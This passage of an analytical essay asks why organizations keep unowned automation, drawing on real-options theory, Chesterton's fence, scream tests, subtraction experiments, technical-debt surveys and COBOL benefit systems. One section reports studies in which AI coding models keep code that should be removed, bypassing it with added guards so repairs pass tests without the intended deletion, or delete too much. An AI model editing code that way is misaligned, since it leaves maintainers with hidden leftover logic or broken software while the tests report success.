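The inequality compares removing the report now with keeping it for T years, but omits the option of deciding later. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, explain that this option can be valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and the future is uncertain, because a company that waits can act on what it learns in the meantime. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) argued that the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores the value of keeping the choice open.

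*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives a rule that applies easily to retiring automation, which is that an organization should act only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. Suppose that removing the weekly report is irreversible because the company will delete its code and data, and that a budget round in three months will show for certain whether anything important depends on it. Waiting would take 13 hours of the organization's time. If removal has a 5% chance of causing a failure, waiting can prevent at most 10 expected hours of trouble, so the organization should remove the report now. At 40%, waiting could prevent up to 80 expected hours, so the organization should wait.

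In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit used this reasoning to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while losing money. A firm that closes may find it expensive to reopen if prices recover. Dixit concluded that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when people make such decisions under uncertainty. This is the best theoretical support for the rival explanation, because it implies that automation may be worth keeping for a while even when it costs more than it yields.

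But a loss-making firm watches its prices and can close next month if they fall further, whereas nobody is watching the weekly report. The budget round will show whether anything depends on the report only if someone looks, and meanwhile the people who remember why it exists keep leaving. Waiting can therefore leave the organization less sure whether it needs the report. The argument for waiting supports keeping a doubtful script if somebody has agreed to reconsider it on a particular date, but it gives much less support to keeping one that everybody has forgotten.

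### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for leaving old things alone comes from *The Thing*, a 1929 book by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. Stafforini's *Chesterton's fence* reproduces the passage. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. Muehlenberg (2022), in *On Chesterton’s Fence*, adds the example of a fence at the top of a steep cliff, which would be foolish to pull down in the name of progress.

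The argument is strong because people may see no purpose in the fence only because they know too little about it. The less people know about a system, the more of it will look pointless to them, and almost nobody knows much about unowned automation. A newcomer might think the weekly report leaves out refunds by mistake, when the finance team might count refunds separately and need the report to exclude them.

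O'Reilly's *If You Never Kill Anything, You Will Live Among Zombies* says that people often don't know exactly what old systems do, but that most of these systems earn a lot of revenue, because otherwise somebody would have killed them long ago. Survival is evidence of usefulness only where people remove useless systems, so this argument is persuasive for a large system whose budget somebody has to justify every year, but much less so for a script that costs no department any visible money.

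Chesterton's rule allows a reformer to remove a fence once they know its purpose, so it requires them to investigate. That investigation can fail if the only person who knew why a script omits refunds has left. A strict reading of the rule would then keep the script forever, and builders could protect their scripts from removal by not documenting them.

To decide whether to remove the weekly report, the organization has to know who needs it now, as well as why it was created. The analyst could explain every line of the report without knowing that the manager later started using it for the budget spreadsheet. The organization can ask people what they use, but this fails when they don't know what they depend on.

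### Switching it off to see who complains

An organization can also find out by switching the automation off temporarily, while it is still easy to switch back on. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) describes how engineers did this with servers nearly a decade earlier, before moving the company's systems to the cloud. They had no good inventory and often didn't know who owned a machine, so they turned off relatively inactive ones and waited for somebody to scream. They had expected to find few unused machines, but about 15% of all machines were unused.

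That figure is evidence against the presumption that whatever survives must be useful, at least for servers at one company. Most of the other 85% of the machines presumably had some use. The engineers ran the test when keeping an unused machine meant paying to move it, so both explanations would predict a cleanup then.

A trial is valuable because it makes a mistake quick to fix. Suppose that a one-month trial of removing the earlier report, which had a 40% chance of failure, would expose nine in ten important dependencies. There is then a 36% chance that somebody complains, and restoring the report and apologizing takes 10 hours, so the expected loss from the trial is under 4 hours. If nobody complains, the chance that an important dependency remains falls from 40% to about 6%. The expected loss from permanent removal is then about 28 hours instead of 95. The organization recovers that time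 in a little over six months, so the removal is now worth the risk, which it was not without the trial.

This also removes much of the reason to wait. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, find that an investor who can completely undo an investment should invest as soon as the project earns enough to cover the opportunity cost of the money. The investor doesn't need to wait for more information, because acting doesn't close off any choices. Switching off a script isn't completely reversible, since a missed report may do some damage before the script is turned back on, but it is far closer to reversible than deleting the script.

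Google often announces planned outages in the weeks and months before a removal, and makes each one longer than the last. The short early outages expose the most sensitive dependencies while the harm is smallest. An announced schedule may also protect the technician from blame, because a complaint during a planned outage means the test has found a dependency, as intended.

Trials can miss automation that matters only rarely. A system administrator writing for the software company Red Hat describes a 30-day process at two employers that included unplugging a machine from the network for two weeks. The administrator found it effective, though some removals had to be reversed. But if the weekly report is needed only once a year, for the budget, a two-week test at a random time has less than a 4% chance of catching that. Two weeks without complaints would therefore lower the chance that something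 important depends on the report only from 40% to 39%. Microsoft's engineers found machines that people needed for just a few days a month or at certain busy times of year.

Yearly jobs can be switched off quickly and deleted slowly. Cancelling the Monday schedule saves the 20 recipients time at once, and the company can keep the code and data for another year at little cost. Emergency jobs are harder because a script that moves customers to a backup server may do nothing for six years and then be worth more than all the reports combined. No practical period of silence is long enough to rule that out, so somebody has to read the code or stage an emergency. Silence can mislead in a third way, because a spreadsheet that can't find this week's total may keep showing last week's.

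### What the theory predicts

Making removal easier should reduce the amount of old automation under either explanation, though it may change individual behavior less than one would expect. If a deletion tool cut the 15 hours of work to one, the expected total would fall to 11 hours, and a single recipient would still need two years to save that much time. Deletion tools should therefore achieve the most when used by a team that works for the whole organization.

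A sharper test is to pay for the same 25 hours from a central budget. The incentive explanation then predicts more removals, while the rival explanation predicts few, because it holds that the organization was already right to keep most of what it had. Google's chapter mentions nuclear power stations, whose designers have to plan for decommissioning and set money aside for it. A similar fund for scripts would still be there after the builder had left.

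If the risk of blame also deters people from removing scripts, paying for removals centrally will achieve less than hoped unless someone also protects the people doing the work from blame. In that case, removals should rise when a standing policy orders them or when scripts become easy to restore, even if the work takes just as many hours.

Automatic expiry should work better than voluntary cleanup. Google distinguishes advisory deprecation, where it asks users to leave an old system, from compulsory deprecation, where it sets a deadline and then breaks whatever still depends on the system. In the company's experience, advisory warnings slightly reduce new uses but rarely get existing users to move. Google gives no figures, and it also provides staff to help people move during compulsory removals, so the deadline can't be credited with the whole effect. An expiry rule reverses the default,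 so automation stops on a set date unless somebody renews it. The work of renewal then falls to whoever values the automation, and they have a reason to do it.

Expiry wouldn't remove the weekly report, because the manager who uses it would renew it in a minute, and the 20 others would go on losing time. The theory therefore predicts that expiry rules will remove automation that nobody values but keep automation that benefits one person and burdens many. If the rival explanation is right, people will renew most of what comes up for expiry, or soon ask for it back. Renewals will overstate usefulness if people click "yes" without thinking. An expiry rule will also wrongly remove some yearly jobs whose users miss the notice, so a fair test has to follow the removals for at least a year.

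## Experiments on adding, deferring and deleting

The incentive explanation applies only if people consider removing old automation and decide it isn't worth their while, and they may never consider it. If people tend to overlook removal, or care too little about savings that arrive years later, old automation would pile up even where one person bore all the burdens and received all the benefits. Psychologists and software researchers have looked for these tendencies in people and, more recently, in AI models. Their experiments used tasks like propping up Lego roofs and extending toy booking systems, and did not test whether participants would retire a script somebody else had left behind.

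### The Lego roof

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on whether people notice that they can improve something by removing part of it. In one experiment, the researchers showed 197 passers-by at an American university a small Lego structure in which a flat roof covered a figurine. A single brick at one corner held up the roof, so any weight on top would bring it down on the figurine. Participants could earn a dollar by altering the structure so that it would support a masonry brick, but they lost ten cents for each Lego brick they added. Adding supports at the other three corners would cost 30 cents. Removing the existing support would also work, because the roof would then rest flat on the layer below, and it would cost nothing.

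The researchers told 98 participants only that each added piece cost ten cents, and 40 of them (41%) removed the support. They told the other 99 that adding cost ten cents and removing was free, and 60 of them (61%) removed it. Adams explains in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More* that people in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. The extra words therefore reminded people of something they already knew.

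This experiment gives the section's clearest evidence that people can keep something useless without any conflict of interest. Each participant did the work, paid for the bricks and kept the money, and nobody would blame them for removing a brick. Most of those who got no reminder still missed the cheaper solution.

In other experiments, people suggested changes to a miniature golf hole. In one, 21% of the people trying to improve the hole suggested at least one removal, and this rose to 48% when the instructions mentioned that they could add or subtract. The reminder had a similar effect on people trying to make the hole worse (28% against 50%), so a belief that more is better can't be the whole explanation. In two earlier versions, the same kind of reminder did not detectably change how many people suggested additions, presumably because they were already thinking of those.

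Practice and attention also helped. Participants had to make a pattern of colored squares symmetrical in as few clicks as possible. The best solution was to clear squares from one quarter of the grid instead of copying them into the other three. About 49% of people found this solution on their first grid, compared with 63% of those who had practiced on three similar grids without feedback. In three further experiments with 1,153 participants, Adams and colleagues gave some people a distracting second task. Those with the more demanding distraction found the better solution on an average of 2.45 grids out of four, and the others on 2.76. An overworked engineer may therefore be less likely to think of deleting something, but the difference was small.

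Fillon, Girandola and colleagues (2022), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes (2021)*, repeated and extended one of the golf experiments. Their participants suggested 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, records this as a successful replication. The ratio confirms that people mostly suggest additions, but it doesn't by itself show that they overlook good removals, since a golf hole may offer more to add than to take away. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that people overlook them.

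These tasks differ from retiring automation. Adams and colleagues designed them so that anyone who thought of removing something would have good reason to do it, whereas someone who thinks of removing the weekly report still has to find out who depends on it. They also asked every participant to change something, and nobody asks the report's 20 recipients to do that. People no longer favored adding when a part was obviously out of place, such as chocolate in a grilled cheese sandwich, but a report that has arrived every Monday for three years doesn't look out of place.

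When a new university president asked for ideas to improve the institution, only 70 (11%) of the 651 suggestions that clearly added or removed something were removals. These data are the closest to office life but also the hardest to interpret, because people may have overlooked removals or may have thought of them and kept quiet. In Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, the decision researcher Hal Arkes points out that a leader who adds people and money makes friends, while cuts have "serious downsides". Meyvis and Yoon, in *Adding is Favoured over Subtracting in Problem Solving*, suggest that people expect less credit for removals. They also suggest that people may assume existing features are there for a reason, which is close to the rival explanation.

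### Extending a messy program

Programmers sometimes borrow the "broken windows" theory from criminology, which holds that visible neglect invites more neglect because it signals that nobody cares. *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (Levén, Broman and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 29 developers, recruited mainly through personal networks and companies around Gothenburg, Sweden. The developers had to add a new type of room to a booking system and a new type of ticket to a commuter ticketing system. Both small programs were written for the experiment in two versions, one clean and one with uninformative variable names and duplicated code. Each developer received one program clean and the other messy, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's work in both conditions. Seven people submitted only one task, which left 51 submissions.

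In the messy programs, developers were about twice as likely to duplicate existing logic instead of reusing it, and more than five times as likely to give a new variable an uninformative name. An automatic code checker also found that they introduced about twice as many faults of other kinds, which suggests they weren't just imitating what they saw. These figures are a statistical model's estimates for a developer with ten years' experience, and their exact size is uncertain because there were so few submissions. The researchers found no clear effect on documentation or on the time developers spent.

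Nobody was going to maintain any of these programs, so developers had equally little to gain from careful work in both versions. A conflict between builders and maintainers therefore can't explain the difference. Effort might explain some of it, because reusing duplicated logic can require tidying it first. The naming result is more convincing because choosing a clear variable name takes almost no effort in either version. But several developers had hesitated over naming because they reasonably worried about making the code inconsistent.

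The experiment is about adding to a neglected system, so we can learn little from it about removing one. It suggests that someone who inherits the analyst's undocumented script will patch it more carelessly than they would a tidy one, making it harder for the next person to understand. This may not hold for everyone. One developer wanted only to "be done with it", but another told Levén and colleagues that the obvious faults had set off a "refactoring spree", a burst of cleaning up the existing code.

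### Savings that arrive later

Documenting or removing a script takes time now and saves time later. Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a benefit less the later it arrives. Some discounting is reasonable, since a saving expected in ten years may never come, but people who discount heavily will put off both jobs.

In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) gave 33 employees of two Greek software companies a questionnaire in which they imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule. They could spend five working days either on a feature planned for later or on adding a library (a package of ready-made code) that had a 60% chance of saving work over the life of the project. Participants wrote down the smallest saving that would make them choose the library, for projects lasting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 years.

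The expected saving covers the five days once the library promises about 8.3 days (5 ÷ 0.6), however long the project lasts. Someone who didn't discount at all would give the same answer every time, but most participants asked for more as the project got longer. The researchers converted the answers to a yearly discount rate, r, with the formula

r = ln(F / P) / t.

P is the saving a person wanted for the one-year project, F is the saving they wanted for a longer one, and t is the difference in years. In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019) put the median rate from this first study at about 70% when the project went from one year to two, falling to roughly 40% by five years. Both are far above ordinary interest rates.

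A simple rule of thumb would produce the same rates. A manager who wants the library to save 10 days per year of the project would write down 10 days for one year, 20 for two and 50 for five. The formula then gives 69% at two years and 40% at five. One participant described a similar rule, saying that the library should recoup the investment "at least over every year". This may still be discounting, because savings spread over five years arrive later on average, or it may only reflect a habit of judging investments by their yearly return. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two.

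The replication by Fagerholm and colleagues used the same task with 129 professionals and students in six countries. It again found discounting, with answers ranging from 1 to 700 days. The researchers also asked which of seven kinds of work people had been responsible for, such as testing, maintenance and project management. They scored each person by the area under a curve of how much that person valued the saving as the project got longer. On this scale, 9 means no discounting and lower scores mean more discounting.

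The median score was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for people with broad experience. A manager who wanted the same saving every year would score 2.43, almost exactly the median for narrow experience. The typical person with broad experience scored like someone who wanted the same total saving however long the project lasted. Neither years of work nor training made a detectable difference. The researchers tested five background factors, so the association with breadth could be a coincidence. Even if it is real, it may not be causal, since patient people might seek out more varied work.

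The imaginary manager both invests in the library and receives the savings, so the scenario contains no conflict of interest, but participants may have had one of their own. Somebody who rarely stays in a job for more than three years has a selfish reason to demand larger savings from a ten-year project, just as the analyst had a reason to skip documentation that would mostly help a successor. The questionnaire didn't ask how long people expected to stay. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that broad experience makes distant outcomes easier to imagine, but people who have done maintenance may also expect to do it again.

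In an experiment by Amanatidis and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues mention, developers were more willing to recommend repaying technical debt in somebody else's project than in their own. Incentives fit this result better than impatience does, because reluctance to do the work oneself could produce the difference and impatience alone wouldn't.

### AI models that keep old code

Santagata and De Nobili reported in 2024 that language models also favored adding over removing in simple controlled tasks. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, July 2026) examines how more recent models edit real software. It uses the term "deletion avoidance" for a model's tendency to keep code that an edit should remove.

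The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, each with a human developer's repair and tests that check new repairs. They examined repairs by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Salesforce SAGE on 197 problems that all five had solved. On an average problem, the models left in place between 28% and 35% of the code locations that the human developer had removed. The models nearly always edited the right file, but deleted the exact line only about half the time.

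In 29% of successful repairs, the models kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it, which the researchers call "Guard-and-Go". If the weekly report had a fault in its block for the closed regional office, this kind of repair would keep the block and add a rule to skip it. The report would then be correct, but the next reader would have more code to understand.

A repair that differs from the developer's isn't necessarily worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore took 34 problems in which deletion was a large part of the developer's repair, and added checks that fail if a particular piece of old code remains. They ran four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of 136 attempts, 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 of those also passed the added checks. These checks still assume that the developer was right to remove the code.

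To study deletion alone, the researchers built the CanItDelete benchmark. They searched the histories of popular Python and JavaScript projects and found 79,074 file changes that only removed lines. They kept 200 of the most complex, each with deletions in at least three separate places. A model received the whole file and a short description of what to remove, so it didn't have to find the right file or write new code. An automatic checker that didn't rely on an AI model's judgment then tested whether all the unwanted code was gone and the rest was intact. Disabling the code or commenting it out didn't count as deletion.

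Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the twelve models, completing 79% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74%. Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 65% and 67%, and GPT-5 scored 62%. The remaining models were MiniMax-M2.5 (48%), MiniMax-M2.1 (46%), GPT-4.1 (36%), Qwen3-235B (25%) and Qwen3-30B (18%). In about 70% of failures, some of the unwanted code remained. The tasks were deliberately hard, so models should do better on ordinary cleanup.

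The researchers then gave five of the models more and more help. They first told the models to delete the code completely without workarounds, then pointed to the relevant parts of the file, and finally marked the exact lines to delete. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Request only | Told to use no workarounds | Also shown the region | Also shown the exact lines |
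|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

(The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 cover the 173 tasks for which it gave usable answers at every stage.)

Stronger instructions barely helped, and only giving the models the exact lines to delete helped all of them. People in the Lego experiment needed a reminder that removal was possible, but these models had been asked to remove something, so forgetting the option can't explain their failures. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble telling where a deletion should end. The failures on CanItDelete probably have a different cause from people's failures with the Lego roof, even though both leave unnecessary things in place. The SWE-bench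 repairs are more like the human experiments, because the models had to think of deletion themselves.

Models also delete too much. With the exact lines marked, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 39 of the 200 tasks, and in 33 of those it removed everything it should have but also made an improper change. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chong and colleagues in which models removed unrelated code and broke working software. When an organization retires automation, deleting too much can be worse than deleting too little, because a leftover block in the weekly report might waste a few minutes, while deleting the wrong block could spoil a budget.

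The researchers added 12,821 examples of deletion to a small model's training data, where they made up about 0.7% of the text. The model then left unwanted code behind in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%, but its success rate rose only from 6.5% to 13.7% because it more often deleted code it should have kept. It also solved 30.7% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 25.4%. The trial used only one model and doesn't show how much the same training would help a much larger one.

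Developers shape an AI model's behavior by choosing what to reward in training, even though the model has no career to protect and can't leave the upkeep to a successor. If the tests accept a repair that keeps the old code, training does little to encourage deletion, just as a manager who measures only hours saved does little to encourage an analyst to write documentation. Ebrahimi and colleagues offer this as one possible cause. Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023) found in *More is Better* that the statistics of English words favor addition, although a later German study only partly confirmed this. The experiments on models don't separate these causes.

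### Separating habit from incentive at work

Of these experiments, those by Adams and colleagues best separate habit from conflict of interest, but they don't show how much unowned automation people keep because they never think of removing it. A reminder could test this in a real organization, because it changes neither who does the work nor who benefits. Suppose the IT department tells the 20 recipients of the weekly report that they can propose reports for removal. If they had overlooked the option, some should now propose this one. The message should make little difference if they had already considered this and decided that 5.2 hours a year wasn't worth the trouble.

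The effect of a request for removals would depend on its wording and who sends it. When a department head asks staff what to remove, the request reminds them that removal is an option, but it also changes their incentives, because they learn that removals will please the department head. Meyvis and Yoon recommend that leaders ask for removals and show that they value them, and that organizations set conditions for ending initiatives automatically. This may be good advice, but its success wouldn't show which explanation was right.

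Another test would compare companies with people who work alone. A freelancer who writes scripts only for personal use does all the upkeep and can switch them off without asking anyone. If freelancers kept as large a share of useless scripts as companies do, a conflict of interest wouldn't be needed to explain why companies keep them. If freelancers kept a smaller share, incentives might be the reason, but so might the fact that freelancers remember what their own scripts are for.

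Habit and incentive can also reinforce each other. Suppose, using the Lego figures purely for illustration, that 41% of recipients think of cancelling the report and a tenth of those find it worth the effort. About 4% will then cancel. A reminder that raises the 41% to 61% increases the share who cancel only to about 6%. Making cancellation worthwhile for half of those who think of it increases that share to about 20% without the reminder and about 30% with it. A failed reminder campaign would therefore not prove that people had already been thinking about cancelling, because many might have overlooked it until reminded and then found it wasn't worth their time.

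## Surveys and estimates of who bears the cost

Whether cancelling the weekly report is worth anyone's time depends on how much time it wastes, and whose. The hours in that example were fictional, but researchers have tried to measure real ones, mostly by asking software developers how much working time they lose to technical debt. Old software also affects people who aren't developers. One economist has estimated how consumer spending changed when old government systems paid benefits late.

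### A quarter of developers' time

*Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) followed 43 developers at six companies for seven weeks. Twice a week, the developers reported what share of their time they had wasted because of technical debt since their last report. Across 473 reports, the average was 23% and the median 17%. Six developers reported wasting more than half their time. In a second study, 47 developers at a German company reported an average of 28.5% across 177 major tasks. Those tasks took up only about 58% of their working time, so the figure may not hold for the rest of it.

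Average waste ranged from 18% at one company to 52% at another, but varied little with a developer's experience, education or programming language. This suggests that the causes lie more in how companies work, or in the software they have, than in the habits of individual developers, though the sample from each company was too small to be sure.

The 23% figure doesn't subtract any time the original shortcuts saved, so a team that loses a quarter of its time could still have benefited overall if those shortcuts got a product to customers a year sooner. It also relies on developers' guesses about how long the same work would have taken in a cleaner system.

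It also does not show that developers lost time to other people's debt. The twice-weekly questions covered how much time they lost, what they spent it on and what kind of debt was responsible, but not who had created the debt. Some developers may have lost time to their own old shortcuts. Some of the burden does get passed on, because in 24% of reports developers said that existing debt had forced them to add more, though in over half of those cases they said this was true only "to a very little extent".

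The follow-up interviews support one assumption of the incentive explanation, that managers can't see these costs. Developers were unsurprised by their own figures, and one thought it reasonable to spend 25% of their time maintaining old code. A manager called the same percentage unacceptable and said they would have acted, or at least raised the problem, if they had known. Besker and colleagues interviewed only four managers, but none of the companies had been tracking the lost time. Few interviewees wanted to start tracking it, even though each report took only a couple of minutes. Developers didn't want the extra work, and managers were reluctant to impose it.

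"The Pricey Bill of Technical Debt", an earlier survey included in Besker's doctoral thesis *Technical Debt* (2020), examined who bears the burden of technical debt and when. Its 258 respondents, about half of them developers, estimated that the debt wasted 36% of all development time on average, excluding time spent fixing or managing the debt.

Respondents working on systems less than two years old put the waste at 34%, compared with 40.5% for systems more than twenty years old, with no clear steady rise in between. If builders mostly left the burden to their successors, we would expect little waste while a system is new and its builders are still around. A team actively developing software seems to soon take on much of the extra work its shortcuts cause, although one member may be dealing with another's shortcuts.

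Everybody on a project seems to lose time to technical debt. Software architects estimated the wasted time at 41% and developers at 35%, but the differences between roles could easily be due to chance. Roles differed more clearly in how they spent the extra time. Developers spent most of it trying to understand or measure the debt, while managers, architects and testers spent most of theirs tracking and discussing it.

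Developers who gave a single overall estimate averaged 35%, while those who reported every few days averaged 23%. The samples were different, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But the frequent reports let developers count extra refactoring, which should, if anything, have made their figure the higher one. People asked for a general impression may remember their worst weeks best, so the lower figure is more trustworthy.

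### What practitioners blame

In *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt*, Ramač, Mandić and colleagues (2021) combined 653 valid responses from surveys in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Serbia and the United States. Each respondent chose a project, described an example of technical debt in it, and explained the causes and effects in their own words. The researchers sorted these answers into categories.

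Respondents cited deadlines most often as a cause, 170 times. Poor planning, ineffective project management and a focus on producing more at the expense of quality also ranked high. The most common effect was late delivery (142 mentions), followed by software that was hard to maintain and by rework. Ramač and colleagues point out that a team could get caught in a vicious circle, cutting corners to meet one deadline and then missing the next because of it.

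Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a focus on output at the expense of quality when managers reward only what they can measure. But none of the ten most cited causes was that somebody else would have to deal with the result. This is weak evidence against the incentive explanation, since few people would say that about their own work and many wouldn't notice it. A deadline is a more respectable reason to give, but it may be only part of the cause.

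The most cited effects are on the project itself, which could reflect who answered the survey. Half of the respondents were developers, and the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, industry groups and social media. Developers will notice a late release sooner than a problem for users, such as a clerk getting two different totals. The projects were also fairly young, with only 11% involving systems more than ten years old.

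### Unemployment benefits in 2020

*COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) estimates a burden that fell largely on people outside the agencies that ran the software. COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that every US state once used to run its unemployment insurance. By 2020, 22 states had replaced those systems and 28 had not. After the pandemic began, weekly new claims stayed above the pre-pandemic record for the rest of the year. Congress also extended benefits to self-employed people and added $600 a week to each payment, so states had to change their programs while handling the surge in claims.

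Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. In June 2020, the state was still processing claims from March. The unit that dealt with rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140.

Navarrete compared credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states, measured each day relative to January 2020. The main model is, in simplified form,

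spending change = β × (COBOL × Post) + γ × (Republican × Post) + state effect + day effect + error.

COBOL is 1 for the 28 states with old systems and 0 for the others. Post is 1 from March 13, 2020, when the federal government declared an emergency. Republican is the Republican Party's share of a state's vote in the 2016 presidential election. The state effects remove lasting differences between states, and the day effects remove anything that affected the whole country at once. β is the extra change in the COBOL states after the emergency began.

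Between March and December, spending fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. The gap reached 4.4 points in the eleventh week and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year. Navarrete applied the 2.8 points to the kinds of spending people usually do by card, over the four months when the $600 supplement was available, and concluded that old systems reduced economic output by at least $40 billion.

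The greatest threat to this conclusion is that COBOL states differed from the others in ways unrelated to software. They leaned more Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about COVID-19 and spent more time at home, which would have reduced spending anyway. Adding the Republican term, a rough measure of this caution, reduces the estimated gap from 4.1 points by about a third, and a better measure might reduce it further. Other checks are more reassuring. Spending moved similarly in the two groups before the emergency, and both received similar amounts per person from three other relief programs. Adding further controls, such as poverty, education and COVID-19 deaths, left the gap between 2.4 and 2.8 points.

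Navarrete also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times, to see how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. The actual gap was statistically significant at the 10% level, but not at the stricter 5% level that researchers normally use.

The pattern across income groups only partly fits. The richest quarter showed no clear effect, as expected, since few of them lost their jobs. But neither did the poorest quarter, and the largest declines were in the middle. The estimate for the poorest quarter is imprecise, so a real decline there may have gone undetected.

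The size of the effect is also hard to explain. After the emergency began, the share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose by only 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere, and the share that took at least five weeks rose by 3 to 4 points more. Navarrete cites research by Ganong and colleagues finding that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Delaying a few more claims in every hundred appears to have reduced spending by about as much as the whole supplement raised it. The official figures understate the damage, because they omit the time people spent trying to file, the people who gave up, and the new program for the self-employed. Lost spending also reduces other people's incomes. Even so, it seems safer to treat $40 billion as a high estimate than as a minimum.

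The study's estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of COBOL itself, which can do the same tasks as a modern language. States that kept COBOL often had other old equipment and less usable websites, so the estimate reflects the effect of neglected systems in general.

Before the pandemic, COBOL states paid a smaller share of their claims late than the others did, so an official who judged the old system by its record in 2019 would have found little wrong with it. To decide whether to replace it, the official would have had to estimate the chance of a surge in claims. Wisconsin later signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million to modernize its system, and Navarrete extrapolates from this to a total of less than $500 million for all 28 states. If that figure and the $40 billion loss are both right, replacement was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a surge during the new systems' lifetime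 was above about 1 in 80. If the loss was a tenth as large, the chance had to be above 1 in 8. Both calculations assume the new systems would have worked, and Navarrete notes other research showing that modernization alone doesn't always fix a state's problems.

The state agencies would have had to find the money and manage the replacement, while much of the loss fell on people waiting for benefits and on the businesses where they would have spent them. This fits the external-cost model. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, had reported in 2013 that some states were struggling to modernize because they lacked funds or had trouble running old and new systems side by side, which are the obstacles the rival explanation emphasizes. These systems had owners with staff and budgets, so giving a system an owner doesn't guarantee that the owner will protect outsiders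 from its failures.

### Why managers keep the systems they know about

In *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, Furneaux and Wade (2011) interviewed managers to find out what influences plans to replace a system. They then tested the resulting hypotheses in a random survey of senior technology decision-makers at American and Canadian organizations.

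Intentions to replace a system were stronger when it couldn't do what the organization needed, when support for it was hard to get, or when it had few technical connections to other systems. Managers soon hear about the first two problems. The third fits the earlier argument about dependencies.

In the survey, past investment did not clearly weaken managers' intentions to replace a system, although both theory and the interviews had suggested that it would. This doesn't prove that past spending has no influence, since a survey can miss a modest effect. Managers may believe, as people often assume, that they or their colleagues keep old systems because so much has been spent on them.

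In their 2017 survey of 112 senior managers, Furneaux and Wade found a less direct role for investment. Larger investments and greater complexity were associated with a higher risk of replacement, which was in turn associated with weaker intentions to replace. Prevailing opinion about which systems are best also had an indirect effect, by encouraging organizations to invest more in them.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a company has spent ten years adapting its payroll system to its own rules. A new system would have to reproduce all those rules and could get any of them wrong. Past investment can therefore discourage replacement by making it riskier, even if managers don't care about the money already spent. Furneaux, in *Information Systems Discontinuance*, lists similar obstacles that don't arise when an organization adopts something entirely new, including users' settled attitudes,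 links with other systems, and large stores of old data.

This is some of the better evidence for the rival explanation, because a manager who keeps a system when replacing it is risky may be making the right choice for the organization. But the surveys can't show that the risks were as large as managers thought. A manager who doesn't want the trouble of replacing a system may call replacement risky to justify leaving it alone, which would produce the same statistical link. Managers may also mean the risk to their own careers. The surveys also measure intentions, and managers can plan to replace a system for years without doing it.

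Judged by the 2011 findings, the weekly report should be easy to retire. It does very little, nobody supports it, and it has only one important connection, which no manager has on record. A senior manager asked about it might well say that it should be retired. It keeps running because nobody asks, and managers can't intend to retire a script they have never heard of.

### Automation that no manager would name

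The surveys of developers miss the weekly report for a different reason: the people who lose time to it work in sales and finance.

Even a survey of those people would probably fail to detect it if the questions were the same. Six minutes is 0.25% of a 40-hour week, and the lowest answer available in the "Pricey Bill" survey was "less than 10%". Somebody could receive nearly 40 such reports and still give that answer. Few people would remember the six minutes anyway, because they lose them a little at a time.

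A better survey would start from the automation rather than people's memories. Researchers could randomly sample scheduled jobs from a company's machines, trace who receives each job's output, and ask those people during the following week how much time it had saved or wasted. They could also ask any registered owner to explain what the job did. This would measure benefits as well as burdens and let researchers compare jobs with and without owners. It would still miss spreadsheet macros and scripts on people's own laptops, which don't appear on any central schedule. It would also miss burdens that arise only in an emergency.

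## Case studies of organizations trying to retire systems

Researchers who follow individual cases can sometimes tell whether a system's retirement stalled because nobody stood to gain from it, because the work was difficult, or because somebody had good reason to wait. A survey can show that a manager intends to replace a system, but not why the work is still unfinished ten years later.

### Four companies leave MS-DOS

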